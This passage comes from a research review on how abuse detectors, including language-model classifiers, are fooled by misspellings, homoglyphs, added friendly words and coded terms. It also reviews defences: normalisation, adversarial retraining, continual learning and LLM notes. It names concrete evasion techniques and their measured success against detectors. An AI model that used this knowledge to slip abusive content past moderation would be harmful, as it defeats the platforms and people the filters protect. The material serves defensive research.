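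This method is poorly suited to abuse detection. A review contains many clues to the writer's opinion, but an abusive message may contain only one. If a ten-word message includes a single "idiot", only about 30% of the samples will contain it, and the majority vote will probably clear the message even without an attack. If the writer has replaced "idiot" with another word, none of the samples will contain the original insult. Sampling sentences instead of words also failed on short texts. On news items averaging 43 words, it raised one classifier's accuracy under attack from 0.4% to only 13.2%, while sampling words raised it to 77.3%.

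### When a substitution changes the label

A misspelt insult can safely keep its label, because "idiiot" still means "idiot", but substituting a word may change what the message means. "You are a fool" is an insult, while "You are a handful" could be affectionate and "You are an optimist" is harmless. Rusert and colleagues expected ordinary synonym replacement to work poorly on offensive text because the substitute is often less offensive.

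They asked crowd workers to compare 50 of their altered tweets with the originals. By majority vote, 31 tweets (62%) had kept their meaning, 17 (34%) had kept part of it and two had lost it. The workers judged meaning rather than offensiveness, so these figures don't show how many tweets had become harmless.

If some of the altered messages had stopped being abusive, the attack would look more damaging than it was. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 abusive messages before an attack and 50 afterwards. Its recall seems to have fallen from 0.90 to 0.50. But if 20 of the messages it now misses are no longer abusive, it has caught 50 of the 80 that still are, and its recall is 0.63.

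Adversarial training teaches the detector to flag harmless text when altered messages are no longer abusive but are still labelled abusive. Developers can discard replacements that change the meaning too much, but automatic measures of similarity can miss these changes because words with opposite meanings often occur in similar sentences, such as "You are an idiot" and "You are a genius".

Having people relabel every altered message is safer but makes training data much more expensive. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen and colleagues had people write new messages, which avoided the problem of reusing labels after an automatic change.

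### Are misspellings and extra spaces easy to defend against?

Rusert and colleagues studied word replacement because they thought simpler attacks "can be easily defended against". They argued that a spell checker would fix misspellings and that a word segmenter, which works out where words begin and end, would deal with extra spaces.

Their own results support them on unusual characters. Replacing such characters with plain letters cut the average loss under one attack from 37 percentage points to 7. Their evidence on word boundaries is weaker. The ensemble lost 64 points when an attack removed all spaces and added one friendly word, and a word segmenter reduced this loss to 33. Extra spaces harmed some detectors far more than others. With a space after every character, the ensemble lost 51 points and Perspective only 2, while the first-placed BERT detector flagged slightly more tweets than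 before. Meta's normaliser also recovered only part of the loss from inserted spaces, despite having a rule for them.

The claim is least convincing for misspellings. Rusert and colleagues cite the TextBugger paper in support, but the spell checker in that paper corrected fewer than 40% of the swapped letters in toxic comments. In 2018 tests by Gröndahl and colleagues, spell checking raised one detector's F1 under a typo attack from 0.40 to 0.67, close to its 0.70 on clean text. With the same checker and the same typo method, another detector's F1 rose only from 0.23 to 0.43, compared with 0.69 on clean text.

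In 2024, Kang and colleagues tested existing detectors on DynEscape, and all of them lost between 10 and 45 points of accuracy on average, though the benchmark kept only messages that had already fooled a detector. These losses also suggest that the defences are not easy, since detectors in use would probably have them if they were.

Misspelling and substitution also overlap. Some of the replacements in the attack by Rusert and colleagues were misspellings that people had used online, like "idiiot" for "idiot". A spell checker might have reversed some of them. They state that simple preprocessing cannot prevent their attack, but they did not test a spell checker against it.

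### Why harmless words should not cancel an insult

A message that contains an insult is abusive however many friendly words surround it. Gröndahl and colleagues argued that classifiers don't account for this because they decide by the "prevalence" of abusive material instead of its "presence".

For example, suppose a simple detector starts from −1, adds a weight for each word it knows, and flags a message if the total is above zero. "Idiot" has a weight of +3, while "hope", "garden" and "well" have −1 each because they are common in harmless messages. "You are an idiot" scores −1 + 3 = 2, so the detector flags it. "You are an idiot. I hope the garden is doing well" scores 2 − 3 = −1 and gets through, although the insult is unchanged.

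Trained detectors can learn part of the asymmetry from their data. In *Towards non-toxic landscapes*, a 2019 study of toxic-comment detection, adding one kind word to each toxic comment changed the decision for 4% to 11% of the comments that the detectors had classified correctly. Adding a swear word to harmless comments changed the decision for 34% to 88%. Longer additions can do more damage. Gröndahl and colleagues appended 10 to 50 words, which sharply lowered the scores of most of their detectors, though the distractors in Kurita and colleagues' test lowered BERT's recall by only about 0.03.

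Language models prompted to classify text have a related weakness. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) numbered lists of sentences and asked them to pick out the toxic, offensive or hateful ones. Recall fell as the lists grew longer and contained more harmless sentences. The sentences were unrelated to one another, so the test isolates the effect of length but doesn't resemble a real message with a distractor.

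Gröndahl and colleagues recommended detectors, such as word lists, that respond only to signs of hate. In line with this recommendation, adding a friendly word to every offensive tweet did not lower the score of the word list that Rusert and colleagues tested, while the second-placed BERT detector lost 14 points. But even before the friendly words were added, the list caught only 54% of OLID's offensive tweets, fewer than any of the trained detectors.

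### Scoring parts of a message separately

A detector can score each sentence or passage separately and give the whole message the highest score, so a harmless sentence can't lower the score of an abusive one. *ToxCCIn* (2021) applies the same principle to words to show which ones explain a decision, assuming that a post is at least as toxic as its most toxic part. Taking the highest score guarantees protection only if the detector scores each part without reading the others. If a neural network reads the whole message before it scores "idiot", added text can still change that word's score.

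Some researchers already score parts of a text separately for practical reasons. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) measures toxicity in peer-review comments with a model that can read only 510 tokens, so it splits longer comments into overlapping passages and uses the highest score. Most social media posts would fit in one passage, so this method would not separate a distractor from the insult. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that when 256 harmless sentences were added to harmful prompts for language models, a score that gave those sentences almost no weight stayed stable, while an average drifted.

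The cost is more false alarms, because every harmless sentence gives the detector another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless message of n sentences with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's tests on individual sentences from Jigsaw comments, Llama 3 had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 28%, and Qwen 2.5 had 94% and 47%. About 11% of the sentences were toxic, so these figures imply that Llama 3 flagged about 30% of the harmless sentences and Qwen 2.5 about 13%. For a message of five harmless sentences, the formula shows false-alarm rates rising to about 83% for Llama 3 and 49% for Qwen 2.5. A stricter threshold for each sentence would reduce these rates but miss more abuse.

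The most detailed test of this approach comes from spam filtering, where senders have long added innocent words to their messages. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, trained a filter to treat an email as spam if at least one of its parts is spam. If pⱼ is the probability that part j is spam, the probability for the whole email is

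P(spam) = 1 − ∏ (1 − pⱼ)

Combining two parts with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 as 1 − (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.05) gives 0.905, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 0.475. The filter learns from labels for whole emails, so the parts don't need their own labels.

Jorgensen and colleagues compared several ways of dividing an email, including cutting it in half and sorting its words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail and neutral ones. In the main test, they added up to 500 innocent words to half of the spam and set each filter's threshold to give a precision of 0.9. In a harsher test, the attacker knew the training data and the words the filter used, and altered all the spam.

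| Filter | Recall, no words added | Recall, 500 words added to half the spam | Recall, attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (logistic regression) | 0.986 | 0.567 | 0.057 |
| Email cut in half | 0.972 | 0.673 | 0.416 |
| Words sorted by type | 0.963 | 0.927 | 0.743 |

The middle column understates the damage because half of the spam in the main test was unaltered. If the filters caught that half as well as before, the ordinary filter caught only about 15% of the altered emails, and the filter that sorted words by type caught about 89%. In the harsher test, even that filter's precision fell to 0.772, and Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

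### Allowing added words only to raise the score

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, removed the weakness from the arithmetic itself. They trained a spam filter whose word weights could not be negative. It flags an email when

w · x ≥ |b|

where x records which words are present, w contains their weights, and b is a negative starting value. Whenever training pushes a weight below zero, the program resets it to zero. In the garden example, "hope", "garden" and "well" would then have weights of zero, and the message would still score 2.

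An attacker who knew exactly how the ordinary filters worked could get every spam message past them by adding seven words to emails from a 2006 collection or four to emails from a 2007 collection. The constraint guarantees that no added word can help the attacker, whereas adversarial training only weakens the link between harmlessness and the words developers add in training.

However, the constraint lowered accuracy on clean email from 96.5% to 82.6% on the 2006 collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the 2007 one. Recall on the 2006 emails fell from 0.993 to 0.820, and precision also fell. Jorgensen and colleagues had found a similar loss of performance when they trained an ordinary filter only on words typical of spam. Added words no longer affected it, but its recall never exceeded 0.723. The innocent words that help an attacker also help a filter recognise legitimate mail.

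In abuse detection, some of those words change the meaning of an insult. "You are not an idiot" contains every word of "You are an idiot" and one more, so a word-based detector with this constraint must give it at least as high a score. Hosseini and colleagues found that Perspective raised a false alarm on a sentence ending in "you're not an idiot", and the constraint would make that error unavoidable. "He called me an idiot and I cried" poses the same problem because it reports an insult. Negation or quotation can cancel an insult, while a distractor doesn't, but a rule that ignores all harmless words treats them all the same way.

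Fleshman and colleagues suggest normally running an ordinary model and switching to the constrained one when there are signs of an attack. On a forum, this would require recognising a distractor in a single message. The constraint also does nothing against substitution, because replacing "idiot" removes the weight that led the detector to flag the message.

### Implied abuse and coded terms

Scoring parts separately helps only if at least one part is abusive by itself. *ToxCCIn* acknowledges that some toxic posts have no clearly identifiable toxic passage. In the light-bulb sentence, "not the brightest" could describe a lamp, and the insult depends on knowing that "bright" also means clever. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that their models recognised explicit abuse more consistently than implied abuse. *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on Chinese text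 and found that more implicit wording raised the average share of missed abuse from 59.5% to 68.4%. Altered characters raised it only slightly more, to 69.5%.

Adversarial training can include examples of implied insults, but these are harder to produce than misspellings. A program can generate hundreds of variants of "idiot" from a few rules, whereas an implied insult has to be written or paraphrased and then checked for its meaning. Learning one implied insult also may not help a detector recognise another, so a detector that flags the light-bulb sentence may still miss "The lights are on but nobody's home".

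Coded terms are ordinary or invented words that a group gives a hidden meaning. Suppose a forum's members start calling people "walnuts" when they mean idiots. A normaliser could replace "walnut" with "idiot" once someone had added it to a list, but it would also replace the word in a cake recipe. Adversarial training could teach the detector to distinguish the two uses if the training data included examples of both, labelled by people who knew the code.

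Explaining how coded language works can also help a language model. *Cracking the Code* (2025) reports that describing to models the types of coding used in implicit hate speech consistently improved detection in Chinese and English. *IYKYK* (2025) describes earlier work on 300 antisemitic dogwhistles, which are terms whose hateful meaning is clear only to insiders. In that work, defining "dogwhistle" in the prompt helped a model explain what the terms meant. But the model was given the terms, whereas a detector must first notice that an ordinary-looking word has a second meaning.

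## Can a detector keep up by retraining or by using a large language model?

Users can adopt a new insult or spelling at any time, so a detector trained once gradually falls behind. Developers can collect the new abuse and retrain the detector, or use a large language model, which may recognise disguised abuse without labelled examples. Retraining takes weeks if people have to write and label the messages, and it can make the detector worse at recognising older disguises. A large language model avoids this delay but needs far more computing time for each message.

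### Retraining in rounds

Retraining in rounds starts with an ordinary detector. People try to write abusive messages that it misses, the developers train a new detector on those messages, and the process repeats with the new detector. Each round produces examples of the current detector's weaknesses, which would be rare in a random sample of posts.

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran three such rounds. They began with a BERT detector trained on Wikipedia comments and asked crowd workers to write messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. The workers could score up to five points, with two attempts at each, and saw how the detector classified each attempt. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original detector and the latest one. Each round supplied 1,000 successful messages, which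 Dinan and colleagues mixed with nine times as many harmless ones. For comparison, they collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to get past a detector.

The table gives F1 for the offensive class on messages held back from training.

| Detector | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
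| Original | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After round 1 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| After round 2 | 78.9 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| After round 3 | 78.0 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |
| Trained on the 3,000 ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |

The zeros are there by design, because a message counted as an attack only if those detectors missed it. The last two rows are the fairest comparison, since both detectors had 3,000 new offensive messages to learn from. Over all three rounds of attacks, the detector trained on attacks scored 67.6 and the one trained on ordinary messages scored 41.8. On ordinary messages, the second detector scored higher, but only by about four points.

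Retraining also made the detector harder to fool. The share of the workers' messages that got through fell from 74% in the first round to 18% in the third. But the attacks that still worked were harder to learn from. The new detector caught 70% of the held-back attacks after the first round, 57% after the second and 50% after the third.

The workers had largely moved away from obvious insults. In samples of 100 messages, 13% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with none of the first-round attacks. The attacks used more negation (23%, compared with 12% of ordinary messages) and more figurative language (19%, compared with 11%). One worker wrote of "snakes hiding in the grass". This kind of retraining can help a detector with such an insult, which input normalisation can't do.

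The three rounds also led to more false alarms. On Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 82% to 86%, but precision fell from 85% to 71%, so about 29 of every 100 comments the detector flagged were harmless, up from 15.

Dinan and colleagues then changed the task. They showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply, and 77% of the replies got past the best detector from the earlier rounds. One worker told a chat partner who loved to read that reading the menu doesn't count. The detector received only the reply, which is harmless by itself. After training on 3,000 such replies, a version that was also given the conversation scored 66.4, while one given only the reply scored 59.0. The three earlier rounds of improvement had given little protection against replies that were offensive only in context.

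### A larger project with smaller gains each round

Vidgen and colleagues ran four rounds between September 2020 and January 2021, using trained annotators instead of crowd workers. They trained their first detector, a RoBERTa model, on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets. The annotators added 41,255 messages, 54% of them hateful.

In the second round, the annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses, and three of its ten prompts for hateful messages were to use misspellings. In the last two rounds, they took ideas from real hateful websites. Half of the messages from the second round onwards were minimal edits of other messages that reversed the label, for instance by negating an attack or changing its target from a group of people to the local council. Vidgen and colleagues call these edits perturbations, but they change a message's meaning, whereas a disguise preserves it. Training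 on them teaches the detector not to rely on single words.

The next table gives macro F1 on each round's test messages and the share of that round's new messages that fooled the detector then in use.

| Detector used in | Round 1 messages | Round 2 messages | Round 3 messages | Round 4 messages | Share that fooled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 | 54.7% |
| Round 2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 | 34.3% |
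| Round 3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 | 27.8% |
| Round 4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 27.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the first two rounds. The scores of the detectors used in rounds 3 and 4 differ by little more than a point on any test set, and annotators fooled both equally often. Vidgen and colleagues argue that the error rate understates the progress because the annotators were becoming more skilled. That is plausible, but retraining on the fourth round brought no measurable gain either. In a simpler version of the training, with every message weighted equally, adding the fourth round's messages changed the score on that round from 73.9 to 72.9.

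The choice of training messages mattered more than their number. A detector trained only on the second round's roughly 8,000 training messages scored 74.9 on the fourth round, the same as the round 3 detector, which was also trained on the half a million older entries. On the first round's messages, however, the detector with the smaller training set scored more than ten points lower.

Accuracy on HateCheck, the set of short test sentences, rose from 60% to 95% over the four rounds. This probably overstates the improvement, because HateCheck tests some of the same weaknesses that were listed for the second round. The detector learned only the disguises that people thought to type during the rounds, which may be why zero-width characters still defeated it in Bitton and colleagues' tests.

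Vidgen and colleagues found that the detector had partly learned the annotators' habits. Its scores dropped substantially on test messages from people whose writing was not in the training data, so they took about half of each test set from such people. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Robustness for Abuse Mitigation with Counterspeech*, Chung and Bright (2024) ran four rounds of their own on abusive messages and the replies that people write to counter them. They concluded, more cautiously, that adversarial attacks did not necessarily improve generalisation.

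Each round of the project took about a month, whereas a user can try a new spelling in a few seconds. Training a model took about a day at most on eight graphics processors, but the project also relied on 20 annotators, who were paid £16 an hour and supported by training, daily meetings and expert reviewers.

### Learning new types without forgetting old ones

Training the current detector only on the newest perturbation type could save time, but it would make the detector worse at recognising older types, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, training only on homoglyphs changes the same parameters that the detector uses to recognise swapped letters, and this training doesn't penalise mistakes on swapped letters. Researchers use continual learning to try to prevent this forgetting as new perturbation types appear one after another.

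Kang and colleagues tested a simple method, DynDetect, on the nine perturbation types of their DynEscape benchmark in 2024. BERT turns each message into a vector, and a classifier labels the vector toxic or not. Before moving to a new type, DynDetect stores a few examples of the old one (the experiments set the number to five). It then replays them during the next stage of training and compares the vectors that the old and new versions of BERT produce. For one stored message, the loss is in essence

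L = L(label) − log(f_old · f_new)

where L(label) measures classification errors and f_old and f_new are the two vectors. The second term grows as the vectors move apart, so the detector can learn the new type only in ways that leave its reading of the stored messages mostly unchanged.

This reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it. One comment, written with swapped letters, told another user not to be stupid. DynDetect recognised it after training on swapped letters, the third type, and kept recognising it through the seventh, but missed it after training on the eighth, claims to authority.

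### How ContiGuard uses a language model

In 2026, Kang and colleagues proposed ContiGuard, which keeps the replay of stored examples and adds two further steps.

It starts by asking a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for notes on each message. The prompt has the model work out how to find the hidden meaning, why that approach makes sense, and what the message probably means. For "You are an id10t", the notes might state that the last word stands for "idiot" and that the tone is hostile. BERT converts the message and the notes into separate vectors, x and a, and ContiGuard combines them:

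f = (x + w · a) / (1 + w)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much the two vectors differ. If a feature has the value 0.2 in the message and 0.8 in the notes, the combined value is 0.2 when w is 0 and 0.5 when w is 1. The notes therefore count at most as much as the message. Unlike a normaliser, this method keeps the original text, so a wrong guess in the notes doesn't erase the evidence in the message.

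ContiGuard next looks for features that separate the classes. It estimates how much each number in the combined vector contributes to the "toxic" and "non-toxic" scores. These are presumably the scores from which the final probabilities are calculated, since the probabilities add up to 1 and can't both rise. A number that raises both scores, or lowers both, does little to distinguish the classes. Training pushes the detector towards a 50:50 output when it receives only these uninformative numbers. Training also reverses the sign of every number in the vector and requires the same label as before, which Kang and colleagues expect to make the boundary between the classes more robust.

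The table compares the detectors' accuracy, in per cent, after they had learned all nine types. The figures for sequential training and DynDetect come from the 2024 paper and are for the order shown, while those for ContiGuard are averages over four different orders.

| Perturbation type | Trained in sequence, no protection | DynDetect | ContiGuard | Trained on all nine at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
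| Inserted symbols | 54 | 83 | 86 | 85 |
| Repeated letters | 59 | 75 | 87 | 84 |
| Swapped letters | 61 | 83 | 85 | 86 |
| Removed letters | 67 | 84 | 84 | 87 |
| Homoglyphs | 55 | 79 | 90 | 82 |
| Masked letters | 57 | 80 | 83 | 85 |
| Abbreviations | 54 | 80 | 81 | 84 |
| Claim to authority | 92 | 93 | 92 | 93 |
| Distractor | 92 | 92 | 90 | 91 |
| Average | 66 | 83 | 86 | 86 |

Without protection against forgetting, the detector stayed accurate on the last two types it had learned but performed close to chance on most of the others. DynDetect recovered most of the loss. Its weakest result was on repeated letters, where a detector trained only on that type had scored 84%.

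The two papers differ on how serious forgetting is. The 2024 paper gives an average of 65.6% for unprotected sequential training, while the 2026 paper gives 79.5% for what appears to be the same training order. Several other methods have identical scores in both papers, and Kang and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the later figure is right, DynDetect gained about 4 points over unprotected training instead of 18.

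ContiGuard's final average over the four orders was 86.5%, compared with 81.0% for the best general continual-learning method in the same test. DynDetect averaged 82.9% over the same orders in the earlier paper. ContiGuard's lead seems to come from the language model, because accuracy fell to 82.0% without the notes. Removing the stored examples lowered it to 84.7%, and removing the emphasis on separating features only to 85.7%.

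The gains by type also suggest that the notes help most where a language model can already read the disguise. ContiGuard beat DynDetect by 11 points on homoglyphs and 12 on repeated letters, but by at most 3 on any other type. ChatGPT handled the same two types best in the 2024 tests. However, the different training orders may explain part of the gain on repeated letters.

ContiGuard did slightly better than a detector trained on all nine types at once, which averaged 85.9%. But that detector had no notes from a language model, and might have done better than ContiGuard with them.

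### New types still need labelled examples

In these experiments, nobody had to label the 2,584 training messages for each new type, because a program made them by perturbing comments that already had labels. A developer can do the same once someone has noticed a new disguise and written a rule that imitates it. For coded terms and implied insults, people still have to find and label real examples. Continual learning shortens the retraining, but it does not speed up the work that has to come first.

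Kang and colleagues found that a fifth of the data, roughly 500 messages per type, was enough for good results, and that training on one type's 500 messages took about nine minutes. At that rate, training on all 23,000 messages of the nine types would take about seven hours, so a platform that keeps its old examples could retrain a detector of this size on everything overnight. Continual learning is more useful if the platform has to delete old messages, or if the model is too large to retrain often.

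Kang and colleagues also tested ContiGuard on the human-written spellings in NoisyHate, a new source of text with mostly familiar kinds of misspelling. The best detector in the original NoisyHate study had scored 67.2%, and GPT-4o-mini alone scored 80.1%. ContiGuard beat both, as did a version of it that used no language model when classifying messages. Both versions did better on NoisyHate when trained on 20% to 60% of the DynEscape data than when trained on all of it. Kang and colleagues attribute this to DynEscape's more extreme perturbations, so more training on generated perturbations may not always help with the milder ones that people write.

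### Large language models as detectors

A language model with no special training loses much of its accuracy on hard disguises. GPT-4o-mini classified 85.8% of DynEscape's messages correctly before they were disguised and 69.5% afterwards. The BERT detector trained on all nine types, which has only 110 million parameters, reached about 86% on the disguised messages. This comparison puts the language model at a disadvantage, because DynEscape leaves out disguises that failed to fool a detector, and GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even when OpenAI released it in 2024. The small losses on disguised Chinese in *SinoGlyphBench* suggest that newer models may do considerably better.

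*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on eight ways of disguising toxic Chinese text. Three change how the text looks, by swapping in similar-looking characters, splitting characters into their parts, or using traditional forms in place of simplified ones. Three use sound, replacing characters with homophones, their full spelling in Latin letters, or the initials of that spelling. The last two shuffle characters or replace them with emojis. Four native speakers checked that the disguised text was still readable.

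Even the strongest models failed on some of these types, and models developed in China had no clear advantage over American ones. Some disguises are ambiguous even to a reader who knows the code. The initials "sr", for example, fit both "birthday" and a phrase for killing someone, so a model has to infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on only ten disguised examples. On two perturbation types, detection rose from under 60% to over 98%. But the model also flagged more than 30% of normal Chinese messages, up from 2%, and native speakers who checked its answers concluded that it still did not understand the disguised text.

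This would be a poor trade on a forum. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are abusive and all 100 are disguised. Before fine-tuning, the model catches at most 60 of them and flags 18 harmless messages. Afterwards it catches 98 but flags at least 270 harmless messages, so precision falls from about 77% to 27%. The model may have learned to flag anything that looks odd. Yang and colleagues warn that putting a few disguised examples in the prompt can have a similar effect.

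More training data, including disguised harmless messages, seems to prevent this. Lee and colleagues trained small detectors on 5,505 pairs of toxic and harmless Korean sentences, with both sentences in each pair disguised in the same way. Training on disguised and undisguised sentences together raised an English RoBERTa detector's F1 on disguised Korean from 33.6 to 86.9, and it scored 92.7 on undisguised sentences. The small detectors came close to GPT-4.1 with five examples in its prompt, and some surpassed it. However, the small detectors had been trained on the disguise rules used in the test, an advantage that a platform familiar with its users' habits would also have.

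Specialised moderation models have improved only slightly. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested nine detectors on hate speech written by language models, including text altered to evade detection. OpenAI's omni-moderation was consistently slightly more robust than its predecessor, text-moderation. The study still judged all the detectors ineffective against adversarial attackers, in line with the original HateBench results. A language model labelled the new test messages, so some of the measured errors may be errors in the labels.

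Reading disguised text and judging whether it is abusive are separate abilities, which is part of the difficulty. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that current language models can tolerate heavy character noise and badly broken tokenisation, but it did not test abuse detection. A model might read "You are an id10t" correctly and still classify it as friendly teasing, or read a scrambled but harmless sentence and treat the scrambling as a sign of bad intent.

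### Speed, and what the older defences still add

Without the language model, ContiGuard classifies about 220 messages a second, so a million messages take about 76 minutes. Huang and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter classifier needed 0.7 seconds per message, so a million messages processed one after another would take eight days. The ratio of about 150 to 1 is only a rough guide, because the hardware differed and ContiGuard may have processed many messages together. A delay of 0.7 seconds hardly matters for a single comment, but the total amount of computing is a problem for a large platform.

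A platform could save time by sending the large model only the messages that the small detector gives a borderline score. If the small detector passed on 5% of a million messages, the large model would need about ten hours instead of eight days. But the large model can catch disguised abuse only if the small detector gives it a borderline score. If the small detector scores "You are an id iot" as clearly inoffensive, the large model never receives the message.

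Using the large model only during training avoids this problem. ContiGuard's economy version learns from the notes and then works without them, much as the best system of Huang and colleagues learned to restore text during training and skipped that step in use. However, in one example from Kang and colleagues, the economy version recognised an insult disguised with homoglyphs, then missed it after training on inserted symbols. The full version still caught it because the notes supplied the original word.

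Fine-tuning clearly still helps, and small classifiers remain fragile without it. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) shows this fragility for several kinds of noise. When a program deleted 15% of the characters in tweets, RoBERTa's F1 fell from 97.5 to 76.2, and inserting characters at the same rate lowered it to 81.2. Deleting words, adding abbreviations and substituting slang did less damage. A version of RoBERTa with an added graph network kept an F1 of 79.6 under character deletion, so changing the architecture recovered only a small part of the loss. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that training on the expected disguises recovers much more.

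The value of input normalisation depends on the detector behind it. Meta's normaliser greatly helped small classifiers handle zero-width characters. A large language model may gain less if it already tolerates such noise, but researchers have not yet established how much a rule-based normaliser would help one. Meta's takes 13 milliseconds per message, so trying it would add only about 2% to the processing time of a model that takes 0.7 seconds.

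## What do the defences do to ordinary speech, dialects and other languages?

Most posts on a forum are harmless, so a defence processes far more ordinary speech than disguised abuse. A normaliser rewrites harmless posts too, and a retrained detector applies what it learned from disguised text to them. Names, dialects and foreign words are especially at risk because they often look like misspellings of standard English.

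### How a normaliser turns a harmless word into an insult

Input normalisation can turn harmless text into an insult, which the detector then flags. Deleting accents turns Morón, a city in Argentina, into "moron". Deleting underscores turns "id_iot", a plausible variable name for the ID of an Internet of Things device, into "idiot". A spelling corrector whose dictionary lacks the Hebrew name Idit may add an "o" and change "Thank you, Idit" to "Thank you, idiot".

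The same rules also restore insults that were deliberately disguised, so a developer can't simply remove them. A context-aware corrector would probably leave "Thank you, Idit" unchanged, because people rarely thank and insult someone in the same sentence. But in "Shut up, Idit", the context would favour "idiot" over the name. A list of exceptions helps only with the names it includes.

Correctors can also hide abuse. *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection* (Wunderlin, 2022) cites earlier research in which standard spell checkers turned censored swear words into "shot" and "batch". The same research argued that deliberate obfuscation can itself be a sign of hate speech, in which case a normaliser removes useful evidence.

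### A small error rate on a large forum

Published false-alarm rates for names, technical terms and foreign words are hard to find, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a forum receives 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 10,000 are abusive, and users disguise 5% of the abusive posts, or 500. The detector catches 150 of the disguised posts without a normaliser and 350 with one, a gain of 200. But the normaliser also makes the detector flag an additional one in every 1,000 harmless posts. With 990,000 harmless posts, that adds 990 false alarms, about five for every additional abusive post caught.

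In general, for N posts,

extra abuse caught = N × a × p × g

extra false alarms = N × (1 − a) × f

where a is the share of posts that are abusive, p is the share of abuse that users disguise, g is the gain in recall on disguised abuse, and f is the increase in the false-alarm rate. On this forum, the two are equal when f is about 0.02%, or one harmless post in 5,000.

An ordinary test would probably miss an error rate that low. With 1,000 harmless test messages, there is an 82% chance of seeing no additional false alarms. Even at one in 1,000, the rate that caused 990 false alarms a day, the chance is 37%. A developer could therefore see no loss on clean text and still deploy a defence that overwhelms the moderators with false alarms.

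If adversarial training raised the false-alarm rate on this forum by about half a percentage point, as it did in Salman and colleagues' spam study, it would add about 5,100 false alarms a day.

### African American English and reclaimed terms

Detectors flag some groups' ordinary speech too often even without these defences. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all five. The classifiers tended to label tweets in African American English (AAE) as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

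Part of the problem comes from the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect.

Detectors also often misclassify reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the four models in the original HateCheck study correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs. The same models classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained many more examples of it. Affectionate teasing such as "I love you, you idiot" can cause similar errors. In a 2021 study, a widely used toxicity service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists,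 and the researchers gave friendly mock rudeness as one explanation.

More recent tests suggest that these problems persist. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found bias against AAE expressions in most of the tools they tested, which included Perspective and Detoxify. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a teaching demonstration, a toxicity model had a higher false-alarm rate on AAE than on standard English at every threshold except the extremes, so changing the threshold would not remove the gap. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds safety systems, found that a small moderation model from 2025 flagged 52% of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs.

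Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tried several ways of reducing the bias and found that correcting the training labels worked best. They used the early large language model GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets into the English more typical of white Americans. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier rated its translation harmless, they changed the tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 50 and, on average, agreed with 84% of the changes.

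| Measure | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless AAE tweets flagged | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| Tweets by African American users flagged | 12.6% | 10.6% |
| Tweets by white users flagged | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| F1, toxic class | 92.3 | 91.6 |

The tweets in the second and third rows had no toxicity labels, so the comparison shows bias only if both groups write toxic tweets equally often, as Zhou and colleagues assumed. The small drop in F1 may not be a real loss, because the test labels contain the same bias as the original training labels.

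A search found no study that tests whether input normalisation or adversarial training on disguised text widens or narrows this gap. There are reasons to expect either effect.

The translations are the closest evidence on normalisation. A classifier labelled 12% of the supposedly toxic AAE tweets harmless once they were translated, so rewriting dialect in a standard form might reduce false alarms. However, GPT-3 also replaced swear words and reclaimed terms, which a spelling corrector would leave in place. A corrector can also introduce errors into dialect. For example, it could change "bruh", a form of "bro" that appeared in one tweet, to "brush", which is only one letter away. A rule that restores censored words would spell out a reclaimed term that the user had partly hidden, making a false alarm more likely.

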